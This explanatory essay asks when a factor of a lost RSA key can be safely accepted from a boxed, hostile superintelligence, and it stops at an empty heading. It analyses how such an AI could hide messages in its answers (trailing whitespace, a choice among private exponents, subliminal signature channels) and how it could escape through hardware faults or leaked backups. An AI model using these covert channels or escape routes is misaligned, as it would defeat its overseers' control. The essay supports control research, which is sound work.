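# Why accepting a recovered encryption key from an untrusted superintelligence is safe, and when it is not

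## The case: a key recovered by an AI nobody trusts

AI safety researchers have long asked what people could do with an untrusted superintelligence, a machine that surpasses every human at every relevant task and whose aims nobody trusts. It might solve problems that people badly want solved, but it might also hide something in the solution, such as a flaw in a drug or a back door in a program, that nobody less capable would find. That risk is a reason to use nothing the machine produces, but such caution seems excessive for a few kinds of answer, where the question leaves almost no room to hide anything. An encryption key is the clearest example.

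Suppose an organisation encrypted an archive of its own records years ago and has since lost the private key that opens it. It still has the public half of the key, a number N that is 2,048 bits (about 617 decimal digits) long. N is the product of two prime numbers, p and q, and nobody now knows either of them. The organisation runs an untrusted superintelligence on an isolated computer, gives it N and asks for p, the smaller prime. The superintelligence returns a number of about 308 digits. A short program divides N by this number, and the remainder is zero.

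The key came from an AI that has harmful goals, but as far as anyone can tell, it is the key the organisation asked for. The argument for using it depends on four conditions: there is only one right answer, a small program can check it, nobody has to read anything else the AI wrote, and the organisation decided beforehand what it would do with the answer.

### How N protects the archive

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled one, the ciphertext, which only the holder of a key can turn back. In secret-key encryption the same key encrypts and decrypts, so sender and receiver must agree on it beforehand. The usual secret-key cipher is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, whose keys are 128, 192 or 256 bits long. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys instead. Naked Security's *RSA crypto cracked?* (2023), an explainer from the security company Sophos, likens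 the pair to a door with one key for locking and another for unlocking, where nobody can work out the unlocking key from the locking key. The owner publishes the locking key and keeps the other secret. The best-known public-key scheme is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977.

RSA is slow and handles only short messages, so software usually encrypts a large file with AES and uses RSA only to encrypt the AES key. The archive in the example works this way, so N protects the AES key, which in turn protects the records.

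To make a key pair, a program picks two primes p and q, multiplies them to get N, and chooses a public exponent e. It computes the private exponent d, a number for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To encrypt a message, written as a number smaller than N, the sender raises it to the power e, divides by N and keeps the remainder. The receiver raises that remainder to the power d and divides by N again, and the new remainder is the message.

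With toy primes 5 and 11, N is 55 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 40. If e is 3, then d is 27, because 3 × 27 = 81, which is one more than twice 40. The message 7 is encrypted as 13, because 7³ = 343, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 55. Raising 13 to the 27th power and dividing by 55 leaves a remainder of 7, the original message. (Real systems add random padding to the message first.) Anyone who can factor 55 into 5 and 11 can calculate 40 and then the private exponent, d. The same is true of full-size keys. Once the organisation has p, it can find q with one division, compute d within milliseconds using the extended Euclidean algorithm, and decrypt the archive.

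So the factors are enough. It is less clear whether an attacker strictly needs them, and researchers keep looking for ways to avoid factoring. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes an attack from September 2026, still awaiting peer review, that would cut the work against an unpadded 2,048-bit key from about 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰. The attacker must first send billions of queries to a device that holds the private key. In the example the key is lost, so no such device exists and the organisation is left with factoring.

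### Easy to multiply, hard to split

A laptop can multiply two 308-digit primes in far less than a thousandth of a second, but recovering the primes from their product is much harder. The simplest method is to try one prime after another as a divisor, and for a number the size of N there are more than 10³⁰⁵ candidates. The general number field sieve, the best published method for large numbers without special structure, avoids nearly all of that work, but the computation it requires still grows steeply with the length of the number.

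Factoring records give a sense of how steeply the difficulty rises as numbers get longer. Researchers measure progress on a list of challenge numbers that the company RSA Security published from 1991 onwards. In 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250 (829 bits), which took the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single processor core, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, obtained the factors of RSA-260 (862 bits) on 3 September 2026. His computation used about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth roughly $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. With many processors working in parallel, it took about two weeks.

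The record as of early December 2026 is RSA-896, which is named for its length in bits, not decimal digits. Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced its factors later in September. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that the job ran for ten days on up to 2,048 graphics processors and used about 30 processor-years. AI coding tools helped both men adapt existing software to graphics processors. Neither result used a new factoring method.

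N is still much harder to factor than RSA-260. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook estimates that a 2,048-bit key would take 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) times as much effort, assuming no better algorithm and no useful quantum computer.

Lu's announcement resembles the organisation's situation. He posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260 and claimed to have used only pencil and paper. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out that anyone could confirm the factor with one division, then guessed that he had been trying primes at random. His technical write-up of 9 September described the number field sieve instead, but the wrong guess about his method made no difference to whether the factor was correct. Cook prints both primes, which end in 581 and 379. A sceptic can start the check by hand by multiplying those endings to get 220,199, which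 has the same last three digits as RSA-260.

Rumours that an AI laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA spread at the end of November 2026. Metz found that nobody had, in the New York Times article *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. More may be known privately than publicly. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption methods now in use. The companies are not disclosing how, according to Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026).

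No public method recovers keys for full AES either. An AI-assisted attack from July 2026 reached seven of the ten scrambling rounds in AES with 128-bit keys, and Keyfactor, a security software vendor, considers even that attack impractical.

### Witnesses, and whether anyone could find this one

Problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check occur throughout mathematics. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a witness, a piece of data of moderate length that lets a simple program confirm the answer in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. For example, "Does N have a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than k?" is in NP because such a divisor is a witness. The organisation wants only the witness, the prime p, which is both the answer and the evidence that the answer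 is right.

NP includes a smaller class, P, of questions that a program can settle in polynomial time without a witness. Nobody has proved whether P and NP are the same, but most researchers expect that they differ. A proof that they differ would not settle whether factoring is hard, because factoring is probably not among the hardest problems in NP and could be in P even if those problems are not.

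Nobody knows whether there is a fast way to factor numbers on ordinary computers. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a list of open problems for testing AI systems. One of them, *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms*, was still marked "unsolved" in late November 2026. To solve it, a program must factor some number about 160,000 times faster than the best classical method plausibly could. Shor's algorithm factors in polynomial time, but it needs a quantum computer that does not yet exist, as Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) notes.

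A polynomial-time algorithm can also be too slow to use. TecnoAndroid's *Crittografia RSA, l'IA avrebbe trovato una crepa* describes a hypothetical algorithm whose step count grows as the tenth power of the number's length in bits. For a 2,048-bit number, that is about 1.3 × 10³³ steps, which would take some 41 million years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

The example therefore depends on the AI finding a factor of N. There may be no practical method, in which case even the most intelligent system imaginable could not complete the computation and the organisation gets no key. There may also be a method that humans have missed, or the software that made this particular N may have chosen its primes carelessly and left a shortcut. The question of safety arises only once the AI has supplied a number that turns out to divide N, and checking that number does not depend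 on how the AI found it.

### The box, the oracle and the bit

A boxed AI runs on hardware with no connection to the outside world except a channel that its keepers control. An oracle AI is one that its keepers use only for answering questions, as opposed to one that acts in the world for them. The AI in the example is both. (Cryptographers use "oracle" in a different sense, for a device that applies a private key on request without revealing it.)

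Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) presents the problem as a fable. A genie, cleverer than all human scientists and engineers combined, wants to destroy human civilisation. It is shut in a bottle and can speak only through a filter, which the owner can program to process its messages in any way. An obvious first use is to ask the genie to prove a hard theorem and have the filter block everything except a valid proof.

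Christiano rejected this. A theorem has many valid proofs, and a sufficiently clever genie could pick one that also threatens or manipulates whoever reads it. He wrote that the owner should be "really, really scared of letting it say anything at all". A comment under the post explains that the filter already keeps out incorrect information, so the danger lies in correct information in which the genie has used every remaining degree of freedom against the reader. Christiano's remedies remove those degrees of freedom, and for one kind of request he wanted a guarantee that only one message could get through the filter. A request for the smaller prime factor of N already meets that condition, because it has only one correct answer.

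The information a message can carry is measured in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely, and a choice among 2ᵏ equally likely messages carries k bits. A filter that reports only "solved" or "not solved", always at a fixed time, passes on at most one bit.

Bits also measure length, and in this example the length of the string differs from the amount of information the AI can choose to send. The prime p is a string of about 1,024 bits. If the AI could send any string of that length, it could use all 1,024 bits to send 128 characters of ordinary text, enough for a short, carefully chosen sentence. If only one string passes the check, the AI's choice of string conveys nothing, even though the string is just as long and the organisation could not have found it alone.

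### What the AI can and cannot do

The example assumes close to the worst about the AI. It has unlimited skill at mathematics, persuasion, finding faults in software and predicting what people will do with what it gives them. Its aims are hostile, and it will use any opening it gets. Why such a system would answer at all is a separate problem, and the example assumes that it has answered, for whatever reason. Christiano tried to solve that problem by releasing each genie that produced a solution and destroying each one that did not, but he later added a note to the post conceding that the scheme does not work.

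The assumption does not extend to arithmetic. However intelligent the AI is, it cannot change whether a number divides N, and a correctly performed division gives the same remainder whoever supplied the divisor. The AI can still try to corrupt the computer that performs the division, or to influence the people who act on the result, and the organisation needs separate defences against both.

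## The argument for accepting the key, premise by premise

A remainder of zero shows that the AI's number divides N, but it doesn't show that the number is safe to receive. This difference hardly matters with an honest helper, whose correct answers are nearly always harmless, but a hostile AI can give a correct answer that does damage.

### Correct and still dangerous

Yair Halberstadt's blog post *Super intelligent AIs that don’t require alignment* (2021) gives an example. Someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof of correct sorting that a machine can check quickly. The AI supplies a program that sorts the list and also starts a nuclear war. The proof is valid and the checker accepts it, because the request covered only the order of the list.

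Countless programs sort a list correctly, and the checker cannot distinguish the harmless ones from the others. Halberstadt calls the AI's freedom to choose among acceptable answers "slack". The AI can make that choice according to its own values, and nobody knows how to make sure that those values match ours. He therefore proposed asking only questions that have a single right answer and where people can tell if the AI is lying. His example is finding the prime factors of a whole number.

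This idea goes back at least to a 2010 comment on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano's fable of the genie. Vladimir Nesov had asked why the owner should not just put the question in plain English, if the genie was already too afraid of punishment to risk a false answer. The commenter jimrandomh replied that in that case the genie would choose an answer that was "correct, honest, and maximally poisonous".

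Christiano tried to remove that choice by exploiting the genie's fears, but the scheme failed. Halberstadt's two requirements concern the question, so they do not depend on what the AI wants.

### Four conditions

Halberstadt assumed perfect security around the AI and did not include the use of the answer among his requirements. An organisation that plans to act on the answer must address both, making four conditions in total.

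The question must have a unique witness, meaning that the checker accepts exactly one string for a given instance. Checking only that a number divides N is not enough, because 1, p, q and N all do. A stricter checker accepts a number w only if w is exactly 1,024 bits long, w² is less than N, w divides N, and both w and N/w are prime. Every whole number greater than 1 has only one prime factorization, so at most one string can pass, whatever N is.

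Checking must require little computation and no human judgement. A short program can do it in polynomial time and never accepts a wrong answer. An ordinary computer can do the division and test both numbers for primality in about a second.

Nobody reads free text from the AI. The system deletes the AI's explanations, working and rejected attempts before anyone sees them. If no string passes, the staff see a fixed notice that there is no answer.

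Finally, the organisation must fix a limited use for the answer before it arrives, and must understand the effects of that use. In the example, a program takes p, computes q and the private exponent d, decrypts the archive and does nothing else with p.

### The argument

If those conditions hold, the case for accepting the key runs as follows.

1. Only one string is a right answer for N.
2. The checker accepts that string and no other.
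3. Nothing else that the AI produces reaches a person or a machine outside the box.
4. The organisation fixed its use of the string in advance, and would use it in the same way whoever had supplied it.
5. From 1 and 2: an honest machine that tried every candidate in turn would have delivered the same string.
6. From 3, 4 and 5: once the string has arrived, it has the same effects as it would have had coming from the honest machine. Any harm it does comes from the question or from the use, and not from the AI's choice of answer.

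Given the toy key, 55, the honest machine tries 2, 3 and 4, finds that none divides 55, and stops at 5. A hostile superintelligence that wants its answer to pass must also return 5. Nobody could ever run this search on the real N, because a machine testing a billion billion candidates a second would need more than 10²⁸² years. The comparison still holds, because arithmetic already determines what the search would find.

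The comparison can establish only so much. Without the AI, the organisation would have no key, so the AI has changed what happens next. But its preferences had no effect on which number the organisation received.

The sorting program fails the same comparison. A brute-force search through all possible programs and proofs, shortest first, would stop at a very short program that sorts. That program would almost certainly contain nothing about nuclear weapons, since the extra code would make it longer. The AI's program differs from this one, and the damage comes from those differences.

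An honest search can also turn up something terrible. Christiano's example is that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. A cure picked without malice would then probably be lethal too, and the mistake would be asking for a cure without specifying that humanity must survive it. The honest machine is therefore a standard for measuring the AI's influence, and the organisation still has to judge whether the question is safe to ask.

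### What could be wrong with the premises

The organisation does not know the factors of N, so it must trust that there are only two. Suppose that faulty software made N by multiplying three different primes, r, s and t. The divisors of N other than 1 and N then form three pairs (r with st, s with rt, t with rs), and the smaller member of each pair is less than the square root of N. A checker that required only a divisor greater than 1 and less than the square root would accept any of these three, and the AI could choose among them. The primality tests remove this choice by rejecting all three divisors. The organisation then gets no key, which is a safe outcome.

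A theorem guarantees that factoring has a unique answer, but uniqueness is much harder to find in other problems. Halberstadt wanted a problem with unique answers into which every other problem with quickly checkable answers could be translated, but he did not know of one.

A more practical doubt concerns the premise about the checker. RolfAndreassen, commenting on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, thought that Christiano had moved all the difficulty into the filter rather than removing it. The filter would have to recognise a proof of a famous conjecture, yet resist manipulation by a genie much cleverer than its designers. Another commenter suggested an automated proof checker. A program that checks factors is simpler still, but it must read a string that a hostile superintelligence wrote, and a single exploitable bug would make the premise false.

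The key's uniqueness does not help if the AI can escape by another route. Halberstadt imagined an AI that may answer only yes or no, but that controls which instructions run on which processors, and when, to trigger a hardware fault that alters another program's memory. He thought preventing this would be extremely hard but a familiar kind of engineering problem, since programmers can already prove that toy programs contain no bugs. A commenter under his post was less confident, arguing that the AI's hardware is part of the world it can influence, and may have more parts than its keepers expect. The argument for accepting the key cannot resolve that objection, because it depends on a secure box that the organisation has to build.

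The premise about use can fail even though the organisation controls it, because people can misjudge what they have received. In an example from the discussion under *How to safely use an optimizer*, a post about getting safe results from a powerful AI that may have its own aims, a laboratory asks such an AI for a plan to cure cancer and checks the plan dozens of times for signs of scheming. It finds none, because the AI has done only what the laboratory asked. But the plan does not mention setting a password on the laboratory's databases, and within a day strangers have downloaded the AI from the backups. Another comment compares such harm to giving James Watt a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity.

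The post's author replied that preventing such leaks means defending against humans and accidents, which should be much easier than defending against a superintelligence. That seems fair for the password, but it is less reassuring for Watt, who does not know what he needs to ask.

The AI cannot leave a safety instruction out of a prime number, but the organisation could still be in Watt's position when it opens the archive. The records are years old, and they might include software that someone decides to run, or a dangerous design that nobody remembers. Decrypting the archive is a bounded use only if the organisation has also decided who may open the files and what they may do with them. The AI may even have answered because it foresaw what people would do with the records.

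Even if all four conditions hold, the AI differs from the honest machine in one way. The honest machine would always deliver the key eventually, but the AI can decline to.

### How much the AI can choose

The AI can send any one of the strings in A, or it can fail to send a string that passes, which counts as a refusal. It therefore has |A| + 1 outcomes to choose from, where |A| is the number of strings in A. This gives it log₂(|A| + 1) bits of free choice.

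With a unique witness, |A| is 1 and the AI's free choice is log₂ 2, or one bit. If no string can pass the check, the AI has zero bits of free choice. A looser check, which more strings can pass, gives the AI more free choice.

| What the checker accepts | Accepted strings | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller prime factor of N, with every test applied | 1 | 1 bit |
| Any divisor greater than 1 and below the square root, if N has three different prime factors | 3 | 2 bits |
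| Any divisor of N, including 1 and N | 4 | about 2.3 bits |
| A sorting program with room for 128 characters of comments | at least 2¹⁰²⁴ | at least 1,024 bits |

Halberstadt's post describes a far more restrictive design, a theorem-proving oracle, that gives the AI one bit of choice, the same as the key does. The AI looks for a proof or a disproof of a statement, and an automatic checker examines the result without showing it to anyone. People outside learn only that the statement is true, that it is false, or that the AI gave up, and they shut the AI down if it gives up more than 1% of the time. If the axioms are consistent, no statement has both a valid proof and a valid disproof, so the AI can only report the correct verdict or give up. Halberstadt thought this design far too inefficient, because each run of a superhuman AI yields at most one bit of information. The factoring question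 gives the AI no more choice than the oracle does, but the organisation gets the whole key.

A small number of possible outcomes is valuable because people can prepare for each one. Christiano observed that when the owner can "explicitly consider everything the genie can do", the genie is unlikely to come up with something clever. The organisation has two cases to plan for, opening the archive and carrying on without it.

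The count does not measure how much the choice matters, though. In the discussion under *How to safely use an optimizer*, the critic who told the story of the missing password added a version in which the AI controls exactly one bit, which decides between two respectable database programs. The AI picks the one that users more often leave unprotected, which makes its own escape almost certain.

Another commenter objected that this gives the AI far more than one bit, because it can select the most important decision in the plan. But if the checker accepts exactly two answers, the AI can only send one of them or nothing. It cannot alter whichever part of an answer it likes. The limit is even tighter for the key, because there is no second answer to switch to. The AI still decides whether the archive opens, though, and if the contents are sensitive enough, that decision could be very valuable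 to it. The organisation should ask for the key only if it could accept either outcome.

Free choice also adds up over repeated questions. An organisation that asks the AI to recover 100 different keys gives it up to 100 bits of free choice, because the AI can answer or refuse each request separately.

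## When there is only one right answer

An organisation that has lost its private key could ask the AI for the prime p, the private exponent d or the AES key that encrypts the records. Any of these would let it decrypt the records, but they give the AI different amounts of choice. Only one value of p is correct, but several values of d work. The number of AES keys that pass the check depends on what the organisation already knows about its records.

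### Writing down the prime

The organisation asks only for the smaller prime, because if it asked for both, the AI could choose which to put first. Only one number is now correct, but the AI can still write it in different ways. Many programs read "53", "053" and "+53" as the same number and ignore any spaces or tabs that follow. The AI could encode a long message after the correct answer, using a space for each 0 and a tab for each 1, and the checker would accept it.

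The organisation therefore needs a canonical form, a single prescribed way of writing each answer. For the smaller prime of a 2,048-bit N, it could require exactly 128 bytes, with the most significant byte first and nothing before or after. The checker must reject anything else, even if the meaning is obvious.

Some keys can also be written in more than one way. DES, the standard that AES replaced, stores a 56-bit key in 64 bits and uses the other eight to detect copying errors. Most software ignores those eight bits, so 256 strings work as the same key. A checker can reduce these to one by accepting only the string with the correct error-detecting bits.

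### The private exponent

A request for "the key" can have several right answers when the key is a private exponent. For example, if N = 3233 = 53 × 61 and the public exponent is e = 17, the usual method is to find a d such that 17 × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 52 × 60 = 3120. The smallest such d is 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which is one more than 15 × 3120.

Decryption works under a weaker condition, that 17 × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 780, the lowest common multiple of 52 and 60. By Fermat's little theorem, the 52nd power of any number not divisible by 53 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 53, and the same holds for 60th powers and 61. Since 780 is a multiple of both 52 and 60, adding 780 to the exponent does not change the result. The exponents 413, 1193, 1973 and 2753 therefore all work. The message 65 encrypts to 2790, and each of the four exponents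 turns 2790 back into 65.

By choosing among four exponents, the AI can convey two bits of information, or about 2.3 if refusal counts as a fifth option. For any RSA key, the number of working exponents below (p − 1)(q − 1) equals the greatest common divisor of p − 1 and q − 1. Both are even, so there are always at least two working exponents.

Without an upper limit on d, every number of the form 413 + 780k works, and the AI can hide a message in its choice of k. The ASCII code for the letter H is 72, so the AI could send H by answering 56,573, which is 413 + 780 × 72. Anyone who knows 413 and 780 can recover the letter. If the checker accepts exponents 1,024 bits longer than necessary, the AI has room for 128 characters.

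It is simpler to ask for p than to ask for d and convert it to a canonical form. The obvious canonical form is the smallest exponent that works, but the organisation cannot apply that rule directly because computing 780 requires the factors of N. A program could use a standard method to factor N from any working d and then compute the smallest exponent itself.

The decrypted records are the same whichever exponent the AI picks. Hellman (1977), in *An Extension of the Shannon Theory Approach to Cryptography*, distinguished false keys that produce a different sensible message from false keys that produce the right one. The AI's choice matters if someone reads the exponent, stores it or passes it on, but not if a program uses it to decrypt the archive and then deletes the exponent.

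### AES keys and known plaintext

No theorem guarantees that an AES key is unique. AES encrypts data in 128-bit blocks. Suppose the organisation used a 256-bit key and still has an unencrypted copy of the first block of its archive, known as known plaintext. The checker encrypts that block with the AI's key and compares the result with the first block of the encrypted archive.

A wrong key encrypts the known block to an effectively random block, which matches the archive with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. About 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys therefore pass this check. The AI could return any of them, although almost all would decrypt the rest of the archive to gibberish.

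More known plaintext quickly removes the choice. Hellman's formula for the expected number of false keys is (2ᴴ − 1) × 2⁻ᴿ, where H is the key length in bits and R is the number of bits by which the checker's knowledge narrows down the message. Each known block adds 128 to R. With two blocks, the organisation should expect about one false key, and the chance of having none is about 37%. With three blocks, the expected number is 2⁻¹²⁸. Three blocks are 48 bytes, less than a line of text, so one surviving document would be enough.

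The formula assumes that AES behaves like a cipher picked at random, which nobody has proved. If it does, the AI's intelligence makes no difference to the figure of 2⁻¹²⁸. The organisation fixed the ciphertext when it picked a random key years ago, which also settled whether a second key fits, and if none does, the AI cannot find one however well it searches.

### How much ciphertext is enough

An organisation with no known plaintext can still recognise the right key if the decrypted text makes sense and the ciphertext is long enough. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the required length, which he called the unicity distance, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Beyond that length, only one key is expected to give a sensible message.

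Pommerening's *Theoretical Security* derives it by counting how many wrong keys would produce a sensible message by accident. Trying every key on a ciphertext gives one candidate message per key. A letter from a 26-letter alphabet could carry up to 4.7 bits, but in English it carries only about 1.5, because the surrounding letters make it partly predictable. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of the language. There are thus about 2⁴⁷ strings of ten letters, of which about 2¹⁵ are sensible English, or one in 2³².

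If h is the number of keys, D the redundancy per letter and r the number of letters, the expected number of sensible candidates from wrong keys is about h × 2⁻ᴰʳ. This falls to one when D × r equals log₂ h, the length of the key in bits, which gives

unicity distance = key length in bits ÷ redundancy per character.

Lin (2024), in *Revisiting the Unicity Distance through a Channel Transmission Perspective*, obtains the same formula by treating encryption as a noisy communication channel.

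Hellman applied the formula to simple substitution, in which each letter of the alphabet always stands for the same other letter. There are 26! possible keys, equivalent to 88.4 bits, and dividing by 3.2 gives about 28 letters. The expected number of false keys falls from about 20 million for a ciphertext of 20 letters to 10⁻¹² for one of 40. Experience agrees with the estimate. Hellman cites the codebreaker William Friedman, who found that people could readily solve practically every such cipher of 25 letters or more.

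Computers normally store each character in eight bits, which raises the redundancy of English text to about 6.5 bits per character. With that much redundancy, a short ciphertext is enough to narrow the possible AES keys to one.

| Cipher | Key length | Redundancy per character | Unicity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple substitution | 88.4 bits | 3.2 bits | 28 letters |
| AES with a 128-bit key | 128 bits | 6.5 bits | 20 characters |
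| AES with a 256-bit key | 256 bits | 6.5 bits | 40 characters |
| One-time pad | 4.7 bits for every letter of the message | 3.2 bits | none |

These figures assume a checker that can recognise English perfectly. The organisation cannot ask a person to judge, because the AI may have influenced the text that person would read. A simple program could instead check that every character is one of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard. This rule provides only about 1.4 bits of redundancy per character, so determining a 256-bit key takes about 180 characters. Any sizeable archive contains far more text than that, and the simple rule is much easier to check for mistakes than a program that judges English.

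The formula is also an average over randomly chosen ciphers. Hellman proved that when it predicts many false keys, every cipher has many. But a particular cipher can have false keys even when the formula predicts none. Hellman's example is a language that uses all 26 letters equally often and always writes each chosen letter three times, as in FFFXXXLLL. If a message in this language is encrypted by simple substitution, decrypting it with any key gives triple letters, so no amount of ciphertext identifies the right key. AES mixes its input far too thoroughly for this to happen with ordinary text.

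Compression is a more realistic difficulty because it removes redundancy, so a compressed archive needs more ciphertext to determine the key uniquely. Perfect compression would make the unicity distance infinite, because every key would then give a sensible message. Real compression programs are far from perfect, and their files contain fixed headers and checksums that a checker can test.

### The one-time pad

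The one-time pad is a cipher whose key is random, at least as long as the message, and never reused. To encrypt, the sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 if the sum is over 25.

Suppose the ciphertext is QXMT. The key GTIE decrypts it to KEEP, and the key PDVG decrypts it to BURN. Every other four-letter word also has a key that produces it, and the ciphertext gives no reason to prefer one word over another. A longer message does not help identify the right key, because each letter adds 4.7 bits to the key while the redundancy of English rules out only 3.2. A ciphertext of 1,000 letters has about 2¹⁵⁰⁰ sensible readings.

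If the organisation asked an untrusted superintelligence to recover a lost one-time pad, the AI could therefore write any letter, in perfect English, and supply a key that decrypts the ciphertext to that letter. The checker would confirm that the key fits, and the organisation would mistake the AI's letter for an old record.

Known plaintext offers little protection here. If the organisation knows the first half of the message, it can confirm the first half of the key, but the AI can still choose the rest freely.

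### Who made the ciphertext

Modern software usually adds an authentication tag to the ciphertext. The tag is a short value, computed with the key, that shows whether anyone has altered the data. AES-GCM, the most common scheme of this kind, has a 128-bit tag. If the key is wrong, the tag almost certainly fails to match and the software reports an error. But a matching tag does not prove that the key is right.

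The tag does not narrow the possibilities to one key. A random wrong key passes the tag check with a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸, the same as with one known block, so about 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys pass for a given ciphertext. For an archive that the organisation encrypted itself, about 20 characters of English text would supply the other 128 bits needed to identify the key, and a page would make it extremely unlikely that a second key also produces sensible text.

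This reasoning fails if an adversary made the ciphertext. *Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2018) describes an AES-GCM ciphertext that decrypts to a photograph of a salamander under one key and a photograph of a kitten under another. The ciphertext passes the tag check under both keys, and both pictures display normally.

GCM computes the tag by multiplying each block of ciphertext by a number that depends on the key and adding up the results. Anyone who knows two keys can leave one block blank, set the tags under the two keys equal, and solve for the missing block. An unoptimised program did this in about 45 seconds.

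Getting two real pictures took more work, because the same bytes have to decrypt to a valid image under each key. Image viewers skip parts of a file, so the researchers hid the kitten's data in a comment at the start of the salamander file and left the salamander's data after the end of the kitten file, where the viewer stops reading. The first four bytes still had to agree under both keys. A desktop computer found a suitable nonce, the starting value that GCM combines with the key, in about three hours.

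The attack worked on Facebook Messenger. A sender could deliver the same ciphertext twice, with a different key each time, so the recipient saw two different pictures. If the recipient reported the conversation, Facebook's servers treated the second picture as a duplicate and kept only the first, which showed a kitten. Facebook changed how its servers handled duplicates but continued to encrypt attachments with GCM.

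Len, Grubbs and Ristenpart showed in *Partitioning Oracle Attacks* (2021) how to build an AES-GCM ciphertext that opens without error under every key on a chosen list, which can contain many more than two keys. The ciphertext grows in proportion to the length of the list. They used such ciphertexts to guess passwords for Shadowsocks, a tool for evading internet censorship. Each ciphertext tested a large batch of passwords at once, because the server's behaviour revealed whether the right one was in the batch. In simulations, they needed 124 ciphertexts to find the password 20% of the time, compared with about 60,000 for ordinary guessing. Most of the decrypted messages are gibberish, but a checker that looks only at the authentication tag would accept any key on the list.

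Cryptographers call an encryption scheme key-committing if nobody can construct a ciphertext that decrypts without error under more than one key. AES-GCM is not key-committing, and Len and colleagues recommend making committing schemes the default. One way to add commitment is to attach a hash of the key, a fixed-length value that is hard to produce from any other key. The guarantee is usually computational, meaning that a second key may exist but the scheme assumes nobody can find it. That assumption is less safe when the adversary is a superintelligence.

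Known plaintext gives a firmer guarantee, but more of it is needed if an adversary chose the key. There are about 2⁵¹¹ pairs of 256-bit AES keys. If the nonce and three plaintext blocks are fixed, both keys in about 2¹²⁷ of those pairs should produce the same ciphertext. These pairs probably exist, but the best general search for one would take around 2¹⁹² encryptions, far too many for any ordinary computer. With five known blocks, the expected number of pairs drops to 2⁻¹²⁹, so even an adversary with unlimited computing power should find none.

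The organisation has to know where its ciphertext came from. If its own staff encrypted the archive with a random key and sound software, the AI had no chance to make it decrypt to a second plausible document under a different key. But if the file came from a stranger, the AI or an accomplice could have made it. It could then contain two plausible documents, and the AI could decide which one the organisation sees by choosing which key to return.

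### Logarithms, hashes and signatures

Many public-key systems rely on discrete logarithms instead of factoring. The problem is to find the exponent x for which gˣ leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime. Newer systems use points on an elliptic curve, but the principle is the same. For example, the powers of 2 leave the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1 when divided by 11, and then repeat, so 2⁷, 2¹⁷ and 2²⁷ all leave the remainder 7. The number of steps before the sequence repeats is called the order of g. Here it is 10, so the answer is unique if x must lie between 0 and 9.

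Powers repeat in a discrete-logarithm system, as they do in RSA, where the repetition gives several private exponents. But in a discrete-logarithm system the order, which is the number of steps before the powers repeat, is normally public. The checker can therefore accept only exponents from 0 to one less than the order, without solving the problem first. The checker must use the true order. For example, the remainders of the powers of 3 on division by 11 repeat every five steps, so a checker that allowed exponents from 0 to 9 would accept both 4 and 9 as the logarithm of 4. An adversary who supplied the parameters could rig them in this way.

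Hashes usually leave the AI much more choice. SHA-256 turns an input of almost any length into a 256-bit value, and a preimage is an input that produces a given value. There are 2⁵¹² inputs of 512 bits, so each value has about 2²⁵⁶ preimages of that length alone. If the organisation asks only for "a file with this hash", a sufficiently capable AI could supply one whose contents suit the AI's own aims.

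Asking for a forgotten password is much safer, if the organisation remembers the password's format. There are about 2⁶⁶ passwords of ten printable characters, so the expected number of wrong ones with the right SHA-256 hash is about 2⁻¹⁹⁰. Both requests use the same hash function, but the short, fixed format makes a second matching password very unlikely.

Digital signatures show how someone can exploit a choice among valid answers. Only the holder of a private key should be able to compute a signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. In ECDSA, a widely used scheme based on elliptic curves, the signer picks a new random number for each signature, so one document has about 2²⁵⁶ valid signatures.

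Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described the danger in 1983 with a story about two prisoners. A warden lets them exchange signed messages as long as he can read everything. The prisoners hide their escape plan in the choice of signature, so the warden sees only harmless messages with valid signatures. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. A signer can send one hidden byte by trying random numbers until the last eight bits of the signature match it, which takes about 256 attempts.

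Some software computes the signer's number from the document and the private key instead of choosing it at random. This protects an honest signer from a faulty random number generator, but it does not close the channel, because a hostile AI would ignore the rule and the checker cannot tell whether the signer followed it.

A unique signature scheme has only one valid signature for each document and public key, so the signer has no choice of signature. One version of RSA works this way. The checker hashes the document to a number smaller than N and accepts a signature s only if sᵉ leaves that number as the remainder when divided by N. With a properly made key, exactly one s between 0 and N − 1 passes. The checker must enforce this range because s + N satisfies the same equation. Several private exponents can work with the same public key, but they all produce the same signature for a given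 document.

### UP and coUP

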